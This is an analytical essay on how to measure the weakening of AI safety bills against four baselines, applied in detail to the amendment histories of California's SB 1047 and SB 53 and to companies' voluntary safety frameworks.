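# Choosing the baseline for measuring how far AI safety legislation was weakened

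## Four baselines and the questions they answer

AI safety legislation aims to lower the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting outside its developer's control. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and the US Congress have written such bills since the early 2020s. Several apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Statutes usually identify these models by a threshold of computing power. The companies typically must publish a safety plan and report dangerous incidents, or face fines.

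AI safety bills tend to change a great deal before they become law, and supporters often complain that a bill "was watered down". The complaint may well be right, but it is incomplete without a baseline, which is the text or situation the law is being compared with. Dilution is the share of a law's possible strength, above what would hold without the law, that is missing from the final text. The same law can show heavy dilution against one baseline and very little against another.

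### From filing to signature

A bill in California begins when a senator or assembly member decides to sponsor an idea. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, the legislator sends the idea to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts the bill, and then introduces it in his or her own house. After a 30-day wait, the bill goes to a committee that handles its subject and, if it costs public money, to a fiscal committee. A committee can reject the bill, shelve it, or pass it with or without amendments. If the full house then passes the bill, the process repeats in the other house. If the second house amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes. If it doesn't, three members from each house try to negotiate a compromise. The governor can sign the final bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds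 vote in both houses.

Congress has a similar process, with more places where a bill can stop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a committee's chair chooses which few of the many bills it receives will get formal attention. The committee may then replace a bill's entire text or report a new bill that its members wrote. In the Senate a minority can prolong debate on most bills unless three-fifths of senators, usually 60, vote to limit it. Congress rarely overrides a veto, so its members normally have to accommodate the president's position well before a bill reaches him.

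Each of these steps gives someone the power to refuse, and sponsors win consent by changing the text. Most such changes probably soften a bill, though a committee can also strengthen one. The published versions show both kinds of change, but not the concessions that sponsors make while drafting, before the bill is introduced. Animal Ask, a group that researches lobbying strategy for the animal-protection movement, points out this problem in a review of the academic literature on lobbying. People choose their opening positions with others' likely reactions in mind, so those others have real influence that lobbying research has no feasible way to measure.

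### One law, several comparisons

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, shows how easily the baseline can shift. A single San Francisco Public Press article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, compared the law with several other texts. The final law has weaker reporting rules and lower fines than earlier versions of the same bill. A July version required companies to report the theft of a model's core code if it could lead to safety risks, but the final law requires a report only if someone is hurt or killed. The maximum fine for a mass-casualty event fell from $10 million to $1 million. The stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed a year before would have let the state attorney general read the parts of a safety plan that a company redacts for the public. SB 53 does not give the attorney general that access. California's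 fines were also small compared with those in New York's bill, which was then awaiting the governor's decision and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences.

The newspaper describes the July version of SB 53 as the bill at its strongest, but that version was not the first text. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* repeats the newspaper's point about incident reports but changes the comparison, describing the rule as a weakened form of the previous year's bill.

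Other observers compared SB 53 with having no law, rather than with an earlier text. The Center for AI Safety, in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, noted that the bill would make California the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI, which is a gain by that comparison. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, reports that supporters regarded the law as a critical first step, while critics thought its requirements might be unduly burdensome. Both camps used the same baseline but disagreed about whether the change was good. None of these statements contradicts the newspaper's.

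### The four baselines

The first introduced draft is the text that a legislator first files. Comparing it with the final law shows what the sponsors conceded publicly, and anyone can check the result because both texts are published. (Placeholder bills and discussion drafts sometimes make it unclear which text counts as the first.) The weakness of this baseline is that the sponsors chose it. They may have practised strategic overreach, putting more into the draft than they expected to keep so that they had something to concede. Sponsors who file a timid bill, on the other hand, will seem to have lost almost nothing. Helm and Sprinz (1999), who measured how much two European air-pollution treaties achieved, declined to judge a treaty by its own targets for a similar reason. The negotiators set those targets, so a treaty with modest ones would look highly effective.

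The advocates' ideal is the law that supporters of strong regulation would write if they needed nobody else's consent. Measuring from it shows how far the law falls short of what those supporters think the problem requires. It is a poor measure of how well anyone bargained, since a sponsor could win every available vote and still end up far below the ideal. The result also depends on whose ideal is used. The San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Tracy Rosenberg of the transparency group Oakland Privacy had backed an early draft of SB 53 partly for its broad whistleblower protections, and found the final text disappointing. Other safety organisations, some of them with money from AI companies, urged caution about how much transparency a state should mandate.

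The attainable text is the strongest text that could have passed every body able to block it at the time. In California, that means the committees, both houses and the governor. The gap between the attainable text and the final law is what better bargaining could have kept, so this is the baseline for judging the sponsors' negotiating or the effect of lobbying in the last weeks of a session. Nobody publishes the attainable text, so analysts have to estimate it from indirect evidence such as votes and veto messages. It cannot be weaker than the final law, because the final law passed.

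The no-law baseline is what would have applied had the bill failed. It includes other laws, companies' voluntary commitments, and bills that legislators would have passed later. Political scientists call the policy that applies if the parties reach no agreement the reversion point. It can differ a good deal from the situation before the bill. Helm and Sprinz give the example of sulphur dioxide emissions in Eastern Europe, which dropped sharply in the decade after a 1985 treaty on the subject. The region's economies collapsed in the same years, so emissions might have fallen without the treaty. Later bills can also change the baseline. After Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, California had no frontier AI law for a year, until SB 53. Someone asking what the vetoed bill would have added should therefore compare it with SB 53 from late 2025 onwards, and with the absence of a frontier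 AI law only before then.

Researchers on treaties have also matched baselines to questions. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, recall that Underdal first proposed two separate measures. One compares a treaty's results with the situation without it, to show whether the treaty matters, and the other compares them with the best possible outcome, to show whether it solves the problem. The best possible outcome is open to dispute, and one definition they list is the best politically feasible solution, which comes close to the attainable text.

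### The retained share

Suppose for the moment that one can put the strength of any text on a scale from 0 to 100. Let F be the final law, N the no-law situation and B the chosen baseline. Then

retained share = (F − N) / (B − N)

and dilution is 1 minus the retained share, which works out as (B − F) / (B − N). Helm and Sprinz used the same fraction for treaties, with the outcome under an ideal treaty in the place of B. Subtracting N on both lines keeps a law from getting credit for protections that would have existed without it.

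An invented example shows how much the results can vary. N is 10 because some companies already follow voluntary commitments. The first draft scores 90, the advocates' ideal 100, the attainable text 50, and the law that finally passes 40.

| Baseline | Strength | Retained share | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First introduced draft | 90 | 30/80 = 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Advocates' ideal | 100 | 30/90 = 33.3% | 66.7% |
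| Attainable text | 50 | 30/40 = 75% | 25% |
| No law | 10 | undefined | none; a gain of 30 points |

An advocate can truthfully say that this law provides a third of what the problem needs, and the sponsor can truthfully say that it kept three-quarters of what was achievable. Newspapers would most likely report the raw draft-to-final loss, which is the difference between the first draft and the final text, with no correction for how ambitious the sponsors made the draft. That loss is 50 points here. But the draft scored 90, and no text scoring above 50 could have passed, so 40 of those points were never achievable. The law lost the other 10 in bargaining.

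If the first draft had been 70 instead of 90, the retained share would be 30/60, so dilution against the first draft would drop from 62.5% to 50%, and the raw loss from 50 points to 30. Both measures would fall even though the law would still be 40, companies would have the same duties, and the legislature would have accepted the same texts. If the sponsors had filed a draft of 30, the retained share would be 30/20, or 150%, and dilution would be minus 50%, meaning the law ended up stronger than the draft.

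The no-law estimate also matters, though it is easier to overlook. If voluntary commitments and other statutes already amounted to 30 points instead of 10, the same law would add only 10 points. Its dilution would rise to 83.3% against the first draft of 90 and to 50% against the attainable text. Two people who read every version of the bill the same way will therefore disagree about dilution if one trusts company promises and the other thinks they are worthless.

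The last row of the table has no percentage because its baseline is the no-law situation, so B equals N and the fraction's denominator is zero. We can still measure the gain, F − N, in points. The ratio of the law's score to the no-law score, 40 to 10, is a poor substitute for the percentage because it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 20 to every score would reduce that ratio from four to two but leave the gain and all the retained shares unchanged.

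A baseline close to N causes a milder form of this problem. Helm and Sprinz point out that small errors in the inputs then produce large changes in the score. In the example, misjudging the final law by one point changes the retained share by 1.25 percentage points against the first draft and by 2.5 against the attainable text. In a hostile legislature, where the attainable text might be 15 and the final law 14, the same error changes the share by 20 percentage points, from 80% to 60% or 100%. The gain in points does not have this problem, so it is the safer measure when little was attainable.

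Shares and gains can also rank laws differently. A law that gains 4 of 5 available points has a higher share (80%) than one that gains 30 of 40 (75%), but a much smaller gain. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) found a similar difference in data on European Union policy. It scored lobby groups by how far an outcome improved on the reversion point from the group's point of view, and the fractional version of the score correlated at only 0.54 with the version that used plain differences.

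### What one number leaves out

The scale from 0 to 100 is a simplification. A statute combines duties, definitions, exemptions and penalties, and someone has to decide how many points a $1 million fine is worth next to a duty to report a stolen model. Two laws could both score 40, one with stiff fines for a handful of companies and the other with token fines for hundreds. Readers who care about different harms could reasonably weigh these laws differently.

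*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring guide that rates a proposal separately on five goals, including safety, civil rights and competition. It argues that every such framework embeds value judgments in what it measures and how it weighs the parts, and that the best one can do is make those judgments explicit. It also cautions against using commercial language models to do the scoring, because their scores vary with the model and the wording of the request. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) ties each score to the provision that supports it. Its scores cover only what policies provide on paper, not enforcement, and the 40 in the example has the same limit.

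A count of changed words doesn't show whether a law became stronger or weaker, since deleting an exemption strengthens it and deleting a duty weakens it. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) presents DocuToads, a program that counts the edits needed to turn one version of a text into another. The paper argues that this number is a credible sign of how much changed, because every word matters in legislation and amendments are hard to get through. It still advises researchers to check whether the edits matter in substance. In SB 53, for example, an amendment that the San Francisco Public Press calls a small change limited reports of stolen code to cases of injury or death.

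Scoring by judgment therefore seems unavoidable, and it is more honest to carry the uncertainty through the formula than to hide it. If the analyst in the example can say only that the attainable text would have scored between 45 and 60, then dilution against it is between 14% and 40%.

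## California's SB 1047: softened by amendment, then vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The legislature amended the bill ten times and passed it at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The amendments softened the bill and the veto kept it from becoming law, so the two losses need to be measured separately.

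### What the first draft required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener filed it, covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models of similar general ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was the ability to help cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks or the model's own criminal conduct.

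A developer who could rule out such harms had to certify that to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, and then escaped most other duties. The rest had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause such harms. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not start training. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

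### Ten amendments

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), a copy of the June text, lists six amendments between 20 March and 5 June. LegiScan's page on the bill (2024) adds four more, the last on 22 August. Most of the substantive changes came in two rounds. The first came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose analysis of the bill (2024) describes it. Wiener announced the second on 15 August, the day the bill cleared the Assembly's appropriations committee. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's co-sponsors, listed those changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) gives the fullest account of who wanted what.

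| Date (2024) | Change | Who asked for it | Effect against the first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 18 June | Only models costing over $100 million to train | Brookings names nobody, but gives the reason: cheaper computing would otherwise bring in smaller companies | Softer |
| June | No more exemption for developers who certify a model as safe | Assembly privacy committee; industry groups had called the certification unworkable | Mostly stricter |
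| June, then August | Compulsory outside audits, at first from 2028, finally every year from 2026 | Future of Life Institute, in April; Assembly privacy committee | Stricter |
| 15 August | No Frontier Model Division | Unnamed stakeholders worried about overhead, according to Calvin | Softer |
| 15 August | No penalty of perjury | Y Combinator and other critics who warned of jail for founders | Slightly softer |
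| 15 August | "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" | Critics, including Caltech researchers, who said nobody could prove a model safe | Softer |
| 15 August | Large penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models | Softer |
| 15 August | No duties for anyone spending under $10 million on fine-tuning | Open-source developers | Little or none |
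| 15 August | No compulsory public price lists | Startups and larger companies | Softer |
| 15 August | Publication of redacted safety protocols and audit reports | Calvin links it to the end of the Division, which would have received them | Stricter |

Brookings considers the limit on the attorney general the most significant amendment. Brookings and Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* both describe it as ending lawsuits over careless practice before harm has occurred or is imminent, but the difference between the drafts is less simple. Under the first draft, the attorney general could seek penalties for any violation, but a court could issue an injunction or order a model's deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial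 Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required harm or an imminent threat for the large penalties but not for injunctions. Calvin points out that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so a judge would still have wanted evidence of danger. The amendment clearly removed the power to fine a developer for careless practices that had not yet endangered anyone.

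The fines mostly survived amendment. They stayed at 10% and 30%, but as a share of the cost of computing power instead of all development costs except labour. For a model at the $100 million threshold, a first violation could bring a $10 million fine. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reported fines of $50,000 and $100,000, but those applied to operators of large computing clusters and to auditors. Anyone who scored the final bill from that article would have judged it far weaker than it was.

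The exemption for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) is a concession only if one starts from the June text. The first draft, from February, put almost all its duties on developers of models that were not derived from another model, so people who fine-tuned someone else's model had few duties however much they spent. The June version extended duties to the most computing-intensive fine-tuning, and the August version exempted anyone spending less than $10 million. Compared with the February draft, the final bill placed more duties on the biggest fine-tuners. It also required less of the original developers, who under the February draft had to take reasonable steps to stop others from turning their models into dangerous ones.

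Brookings thinks that reasonable assurance probably demanded more of developers than reasonable care does, but that courts have hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care. It expects that the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care meant less rigour and more legal certainty. Some of the pressure for the change rested on a mistake, because when the Caltech researchers objected, the bill already stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

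Other changes drew less attention. The final text dropped the ban on training a model that posed an unreasonable risk and prohibited only its use or release. It narrowed the incidents that developers had to report within 72 hours to those that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. But it extended whistleblower protection to contractors and to warnings about models outside the bill's thresholds. It also allowed punitive damages.

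### Whether an earlier bill was the first draft

Wiener had released an outline in September 2023, according to Platformer. It was Senate Bill 294, which Kris Yotam's wiki entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* calls an intent bill. An intent bill states what the legislature means to do and leaves the enforceable text for later.

The February 2024 text of SB 1047 is a better baseline than SB 294 because it is the first text that a company could have violated. SB 294 could be called the first draft if that means the first thing a legislator filed on the subject, but it imposed no duties and so was no stronger than having no law. With SB 294 as the baseline, the retained share would be undefined and every version of SB 1047 would count as a strengthening.

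Wiener says he had been gathering feedback from industry and others since he released the outline, which gave opponents nearly five months to influence the February text. Any concessions he made in that time would have weakened the bill before it was introduced, and the published versions don't show them.

### Four baselines, two outcomes

Much of the first draft survived in the August text. Developers still had to write and follow a safety protocol, secure their models, be able to shut them down and report incidents, and the attorney general could still sue. The audit and publication requirements were stronger than in February. How much the bill was diluted depends mainly on how much weight one gives to penalties that apply before harm occurs. Someone who thinks the bill was meant to deter carelessness would say it lost its most important part, while someone who values outside scrutiny might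 consider the August text close to the original.

On independent audits, the final bill was closer than the first draft to what its advocates wanted. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April, quotes several requests from the Future of Life Institute, a supporter of the bill. The institute wanted compulsory independent audits, no $500 million damage threshold, and limits on private donations to a public computing cluster that the bill would create. The final text required the audits, but it kept the damage threshold, adding mass casualties as an alternative, and still allowed private donations. However, these were requests about a bill that had already been introduced. A year earlier the institute had called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, and both versions of the bill fall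 far short of that.

The attainable text had to satisfy the governor too, and the August text did not. The August text passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the bill had passed with enough votes in the Senate but six too few in the Assembly. FastDemocracy's page on the bill (2024) lists the last action as the Senate's pending consideration of the veto. The strongest text that could have become law in 2024 was therefore either weaker than the August text or a different kind of bill.

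Compared with having no law, the August text would have been a gain, but a smaller one than its list of duties suggests. The Judiciary Committee noted that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already promised the White House to test their models before release and protect them from theft. Brookings adds that developers already owed reasonable care under general negligence law, so the sponsors moved the bill closer to existing law when they accepted that standard. The bill would still have made the companies' promises legally binding and required audits and incident reports.

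Because of the veto, none of this took effect. The final outcome was the same as having no law, so F equals N in the formula and dilution is 100% against any baseline stronger than no law, with or without the amendments.

### What the concessions bought

The amendments mostly won Anthropic over. Andrews reports in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that many of them followed the company's suggestions, though Wiener did not accept them all. On 21 August, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the burden of the amended bill was likely manageable, and Brice reports that the company thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs. It remained wary of broad enforcement.

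Few other opponents changed their position. OpenAI came out against the bill in the same week, arguing that Congress should regulate AI safety. Meta and Mozilla, which builds open-source software, remained opposed. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, had asked Newsom to veto the bill shortly before the August changes, and Lofgren said afterwards that her core concerns remained. Nancy Pelosi also joined the opposition. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May and 30–9 in August, after the sponsors had made their concessions.

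The bill might have died in the Assembly without the amendments. The appropriations committee passed it on the day Wiener announced them, which may not be a coincidence. If the amendments were necessary, they got the bill through the legislature, and it lacked only the governor's signature.

Newsom did not reject state regulation in his veto message, and he wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted adaptable rules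 based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing.

Hardly any of the amendments answered these points, and one made the bill more vulnerable to the first. The February draft covered models that matched the largest ones in ability, however much computing power went into them. The $100 million floor, added to reassure small companies, excluded cheaper models. Critics had already raised this problem by April, when the Judiciary Committee's analysis quoted a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which said that the bill equated size with risk and would miss small but malicious models.

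The sponsors partly addressed adaptability. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, although only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor, except for inflation adjustments. The sponsors did not address high-risk settings, which would have been hard to do without writing a different bill because SB 1047 regulated models, not their uses.

Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his public message, including pressure from companies and members of Congress. But if he meant what he wrote, further softening of the same kind would not have saved the bill. The law he described as acceptable had a different target, though on a single scale of strength it would look like a weaker SB 1047. He signed SB 53 within a year.

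### Were the August changes held back?

*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published on the website From the New World, accused Wiener of bad faith. It granted that the August amendments improved the bill, but argued that they should have come in April, and would have if he had genuinely wanted to improve it. It claimed that he saved them for August to control the story around the bill, as a company would with a product launch. The sponsors disagreed. Calvin attributed the changes to productive conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and Wiener said that he had accepted reasonable proposals and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others.

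The accusation is that the sponsors delayed concessions, which is not quite strategic overreach. A sponsor can pad a draft and concede the padding immediately, or draft in good faith and withhold a concession until it is worth more. Drafts and emails from before February 2024 would show padding if they marked some provisions as expendable. The best evidence of delay would be dated requests for changes. If the sponsors privately accepted a change in April and published it in August, the critic is right. Neither kind of document is in the public record, so only weaker tests are possible.

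One test is whether opponents had raised the relevant complaints by April, and they had raised some of them. The April analysis quotes the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objecting that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm, and the coalition objecting that the bill reached downstream fine-tuning. Wiener could have changed the legal standard then. But the quoted objections do not mention perjury, the existence of the Division, or penalties before harm. The committee suggested that Wiener might strengthen the Division and the attorney general, so abolishing the Division that month would have meant defying the committee whose votes he needed.

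The sequence of versions also counts against the idea that Wiener simply waited. He amended the bill three times in April. In June, according to the Assembly privacy committee, he committed to further work on enforcement, whistleblowers and moving the public computing cluster into the state's university system. All three appear in Calvin's August list. This is consistent with an ongoing negotiation, but it also means he knew by June that the enforcement rules would change.

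Sincere support for a provision is evidence that it wasn't padding. The sponsors dropped the compulsory price lists, which one of them, Economic Security California Action, had defended in April as a protection for small firms. The perjury clause looks more like padding. Brookings doubts that removing it would have made much difference, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and must prove a knowing lie. The clause was a good bargaining chip because it frightened opponents and the sponsors could drop it with little loss, but it may have been ordinary drafting that turned out to alarm people.

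From the New World described the text carelessly when it claimed that the sponsors had merely renamed the Frontier Model Division as the Board of Frontier Models. The June version already contained both bodies, with the Board above the Division. The August amendments expanded the Board from five members to nine and moved three of the Division's functions to an existing agency, whose rules the Board would approve. They dropped the Division's other work, such as accrediting auditors and publishing anonymised incident reports. Oversight continued in some form, as the website said, but the Division was abolished in more than name.

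The record fits the sponsors' account better on the Division and the enforcement rules, but the critic's account may be right about the legal standard. If the perjury clause was padding, measuring from the first draft slightly overstates what SB 1047 lost by amendment, because that clause did little. The limit on penalties, which a company had requested, was a real loss by Brookings' account. Whether a high opening draft helps its drafters is a separate question, which bargaining experiments address.

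## California's SB 53: a law stronger than its own first draft

Wiener filed Senate Bill 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. As filed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has one sentence of operative text. It declares that the legislature intends to pass safeguards for frontier models and to build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the findings of an expert group that Newsom had convened but that had not yet reported. Like Wiener's intent bill of 2023, this text imposed no duties, so it is equivalent to having no law. The first text with substantive provisions came seven weeks later, and the signed law is much stronger than that one too.

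### From a placeholder to a transparency law

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists seven amendments between February and September. In the first, on 27 February, the California Legislature replaced the bill's statement of intent with two measures that SB 1047 had also contained: a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the March version, adds that developers had to give staff an anonymous way to report critical risks. The bill did not yet require safety plans or incident reports. The Senate passed it on 28 May by 37 to 0.

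Newsom's expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report on 17 June. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. The report endorsed no bill, but it recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents, that whistleblower protection cover dangerous conduct even when it breaks no law, and that outsiders check companies' claims.

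Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 so that it would require the largest developers to publish safety protocols and risk evaluations, and to report critical incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the working group for these provisions. It also mentioned that the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision barring states from regulating AI, which may have affected the timing. But the January placeholder already named the working group, so the sponsors probably meant from the start to wait for its report.

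The Assembly's privacy committee then strengthened the bill further. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, pointed out that Wiener's text lacked the outside checks that the working group had called for. Wiener agreed to add yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. He also agreed to a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers and to lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. One change weakened the bill by exempting developers with revenue of $100 million or less. The 17 July version, which included these amendments, was the bill's strongest.

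### What the September amendments removed

Two more rounds of amendment followed, on 2 and 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the 11 September hearing, lists what changed after July and attributes the narrowing to opposition concerns. The committee's July analysis described a "light-touch approach" and a bill "narrower" than SB 1047, while its September analysis described a "very light-touch" approach and a "much narrower" bill. The bill was not amended after 5 September, so Newsom signed that version on the 29th.

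The audit requirement disappeared from the bill seven weeks after it was added. Large developers must still describe how they use outside assessors and disclose, with each new model, how far those assessors were involved. A company that involves none can apparently comply by saying so.

The amendments narrowed whistleblower protection. The July text protected employees generally, corporate officers, board members, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. Early drafts were also broad. The signed law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee noted that outside testers and auditors had lost their protection. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Wiener later could not recall key details of the last-minute changes. The practical loss is probably smaller than the new wording suggests, because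 California's Labor Code already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and breaching SB 53 is now a violation of law. But the Labor Code rule does not protect contractors, or employees outside the risk roles who report a danger that is legal.

The final law also dropped several other protections. Developers no longer have to publish their assessments of models they use only internally. Instead, they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The July text required them to report the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds, but the final list of reportable incidents omits this. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer, and a state agency now only advises the legislature on it. A new clause overrides local rules on frontier models.

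The maximum fine fell from $10 million in the July text to $1 million in the signed law, but the higher figure applied only to a second or later knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of that kind carried a fine of at most $1 million, and a harmless, unknowing violation at most $10,000, after a 30-day chance to fix it. The signed law has a single ceiling of $1 million, scales fines to severity, and has no such grace period. It is therefore softer on repeat offenders and, on paper, harsher on companies that file a report late.

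Some late changes strengthened the bill. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish a safety protocol, and the signed law also requires them to comply with it. Raising the revenue threshold for a large developer to $500 million freed mid-sized companies from most duties. However, any company that trains a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must now publish a basic report about the model and report incidents, but only large developers face the fines.

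### The signed law against four baselines

| | No law | First draft with content (27 February 2025) | July version (17 July 2025) | SB 1047 as passed (August 2024) | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Voluntary | None | Publish and implement | Publish and follow; take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish, implement and comply |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | None | None | None | Yes | None |
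| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly from 2030 | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports to the state | None | None | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees who report illegal conduct | Employees and contractors | Employees, and contractors working on catastrophic risk | Employees and contractors | Employees working on safety risks |
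| Largest fine for a developer | None | No safety duties to enforce | $10 million | 30% of the model's computing cost | $1 million |

Suppose, for illustration, that having no law scores 20, the February draft 25, the signed law 45, the July version 60 and SB 1047 80. Measured from the no-law score, the signed law has 62.5% of the July version's strength, a dilution of 37.5%, and about 42% of SB 1047's, a dilution of about 58%. It has five times the strength of the February draft (25 points against 5), so dilution from that baseline is minus 400%.

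That figure is unreliable because the February draft's score is so close to the score for having no law. If the draft had scored 26 instead of 25, the figure would be minus 317%. The law's 20-point gain over the draft is a more reliable measure.

Total dilution can also be negative even when one provision was weakened. The February draft protected more whistleblowers than the signed law does, so dilution on that provision is positive. Someone who backed the bill mainly for those protections could reasonably call the signed law a retreat.

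The comparison also depends on which July text is the baseline. Wiener's version of 8 July had no audits, so dropping them did not weaken the law relative to that text. That version also left the fines blank and set the threshold for catastrophe at 100 people, and the signed law is stronger on both. But the 8 July version had wider whistleblower protections and no revenue threshold.

### One bill or one campaign

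The February draft was so modest partly because of what had happened to SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, and Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both. In a letter of support that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Anthropic said its position reflected lessons from SB 1047 and contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. By the time SB 53 had any content, its sponsors had already given up SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky models, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and the duty of reasonable care, so these concessions don't appear among SB 53's amendments.

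SB 53 was softened before it was introduced, and comparing it with SB 1047, its failed predecessor, shows some of the changes. That is a good reason to treat the two bills as one campaign. If we do, the first draft is SB 1047's text of February 2024, and SB 53 looks heavily diluted.

There are also reasons to use SB 53's own first draft as the baseline. SB 1047 never became law, so part of its strength was never attainable and can't count as lost. It also isn't obvious where a campaign begins or ends. This one could start with Wiener's 2023 intent bill or an advocacy group's earlier demands, and it could extend to New York, whose legislature later rewrote its own AI safety law on SB 53's model. Each extension gives the analyst another possible baseline.

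Measuring from a bill's first draft shows how the legislature changed it. In SB 53's case, the legislature added a great deal and then removed some of what it had added. Measuring from the start of the campaign shows how much supporters gave up between their first serious attempt and the law they got. I would link two bills in this way only if they share an author and most of their sponsors, and the second responds to the defeat of the first. SB 53 meets all of these conditions.

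SB 53 also casts doubt on one of the reasons Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so its full duties fall on even fewer companies. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made this point in September, quoting the working group's warning that small firms can build risky models. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so his objection about scope was probably not decisive. The move from mandates to disclosure, on the advice of experts he had chosen, may have mattered more.

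### What companies had already promised

SB 53 added less than it would have if companies had been doing nothing. Wiener said in his announcement that the bill codified voluntary agreements, and Anthropic wrote that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. These companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also keep such a framework and send updates to EU officials, whatever California does.

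For those companies, the duty to publish a framework added little on the day of signing. The law mainly added a legal duty to follow the framework, fines, incident reports to the state, confidential summaries of internal risks and some whistleblower protection. It added more for developers that had published nothing. The voluntary promises might also not have lasted. Anthropic argued in its letter that, without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

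### Frameworks that change without notice

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested how stable these promises are. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with the changelogs, marked-up texts and announcements the companies published about each revision. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared the commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or new, for a total of 710 entries. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the commitment's scope, its threshold or how binding it was.

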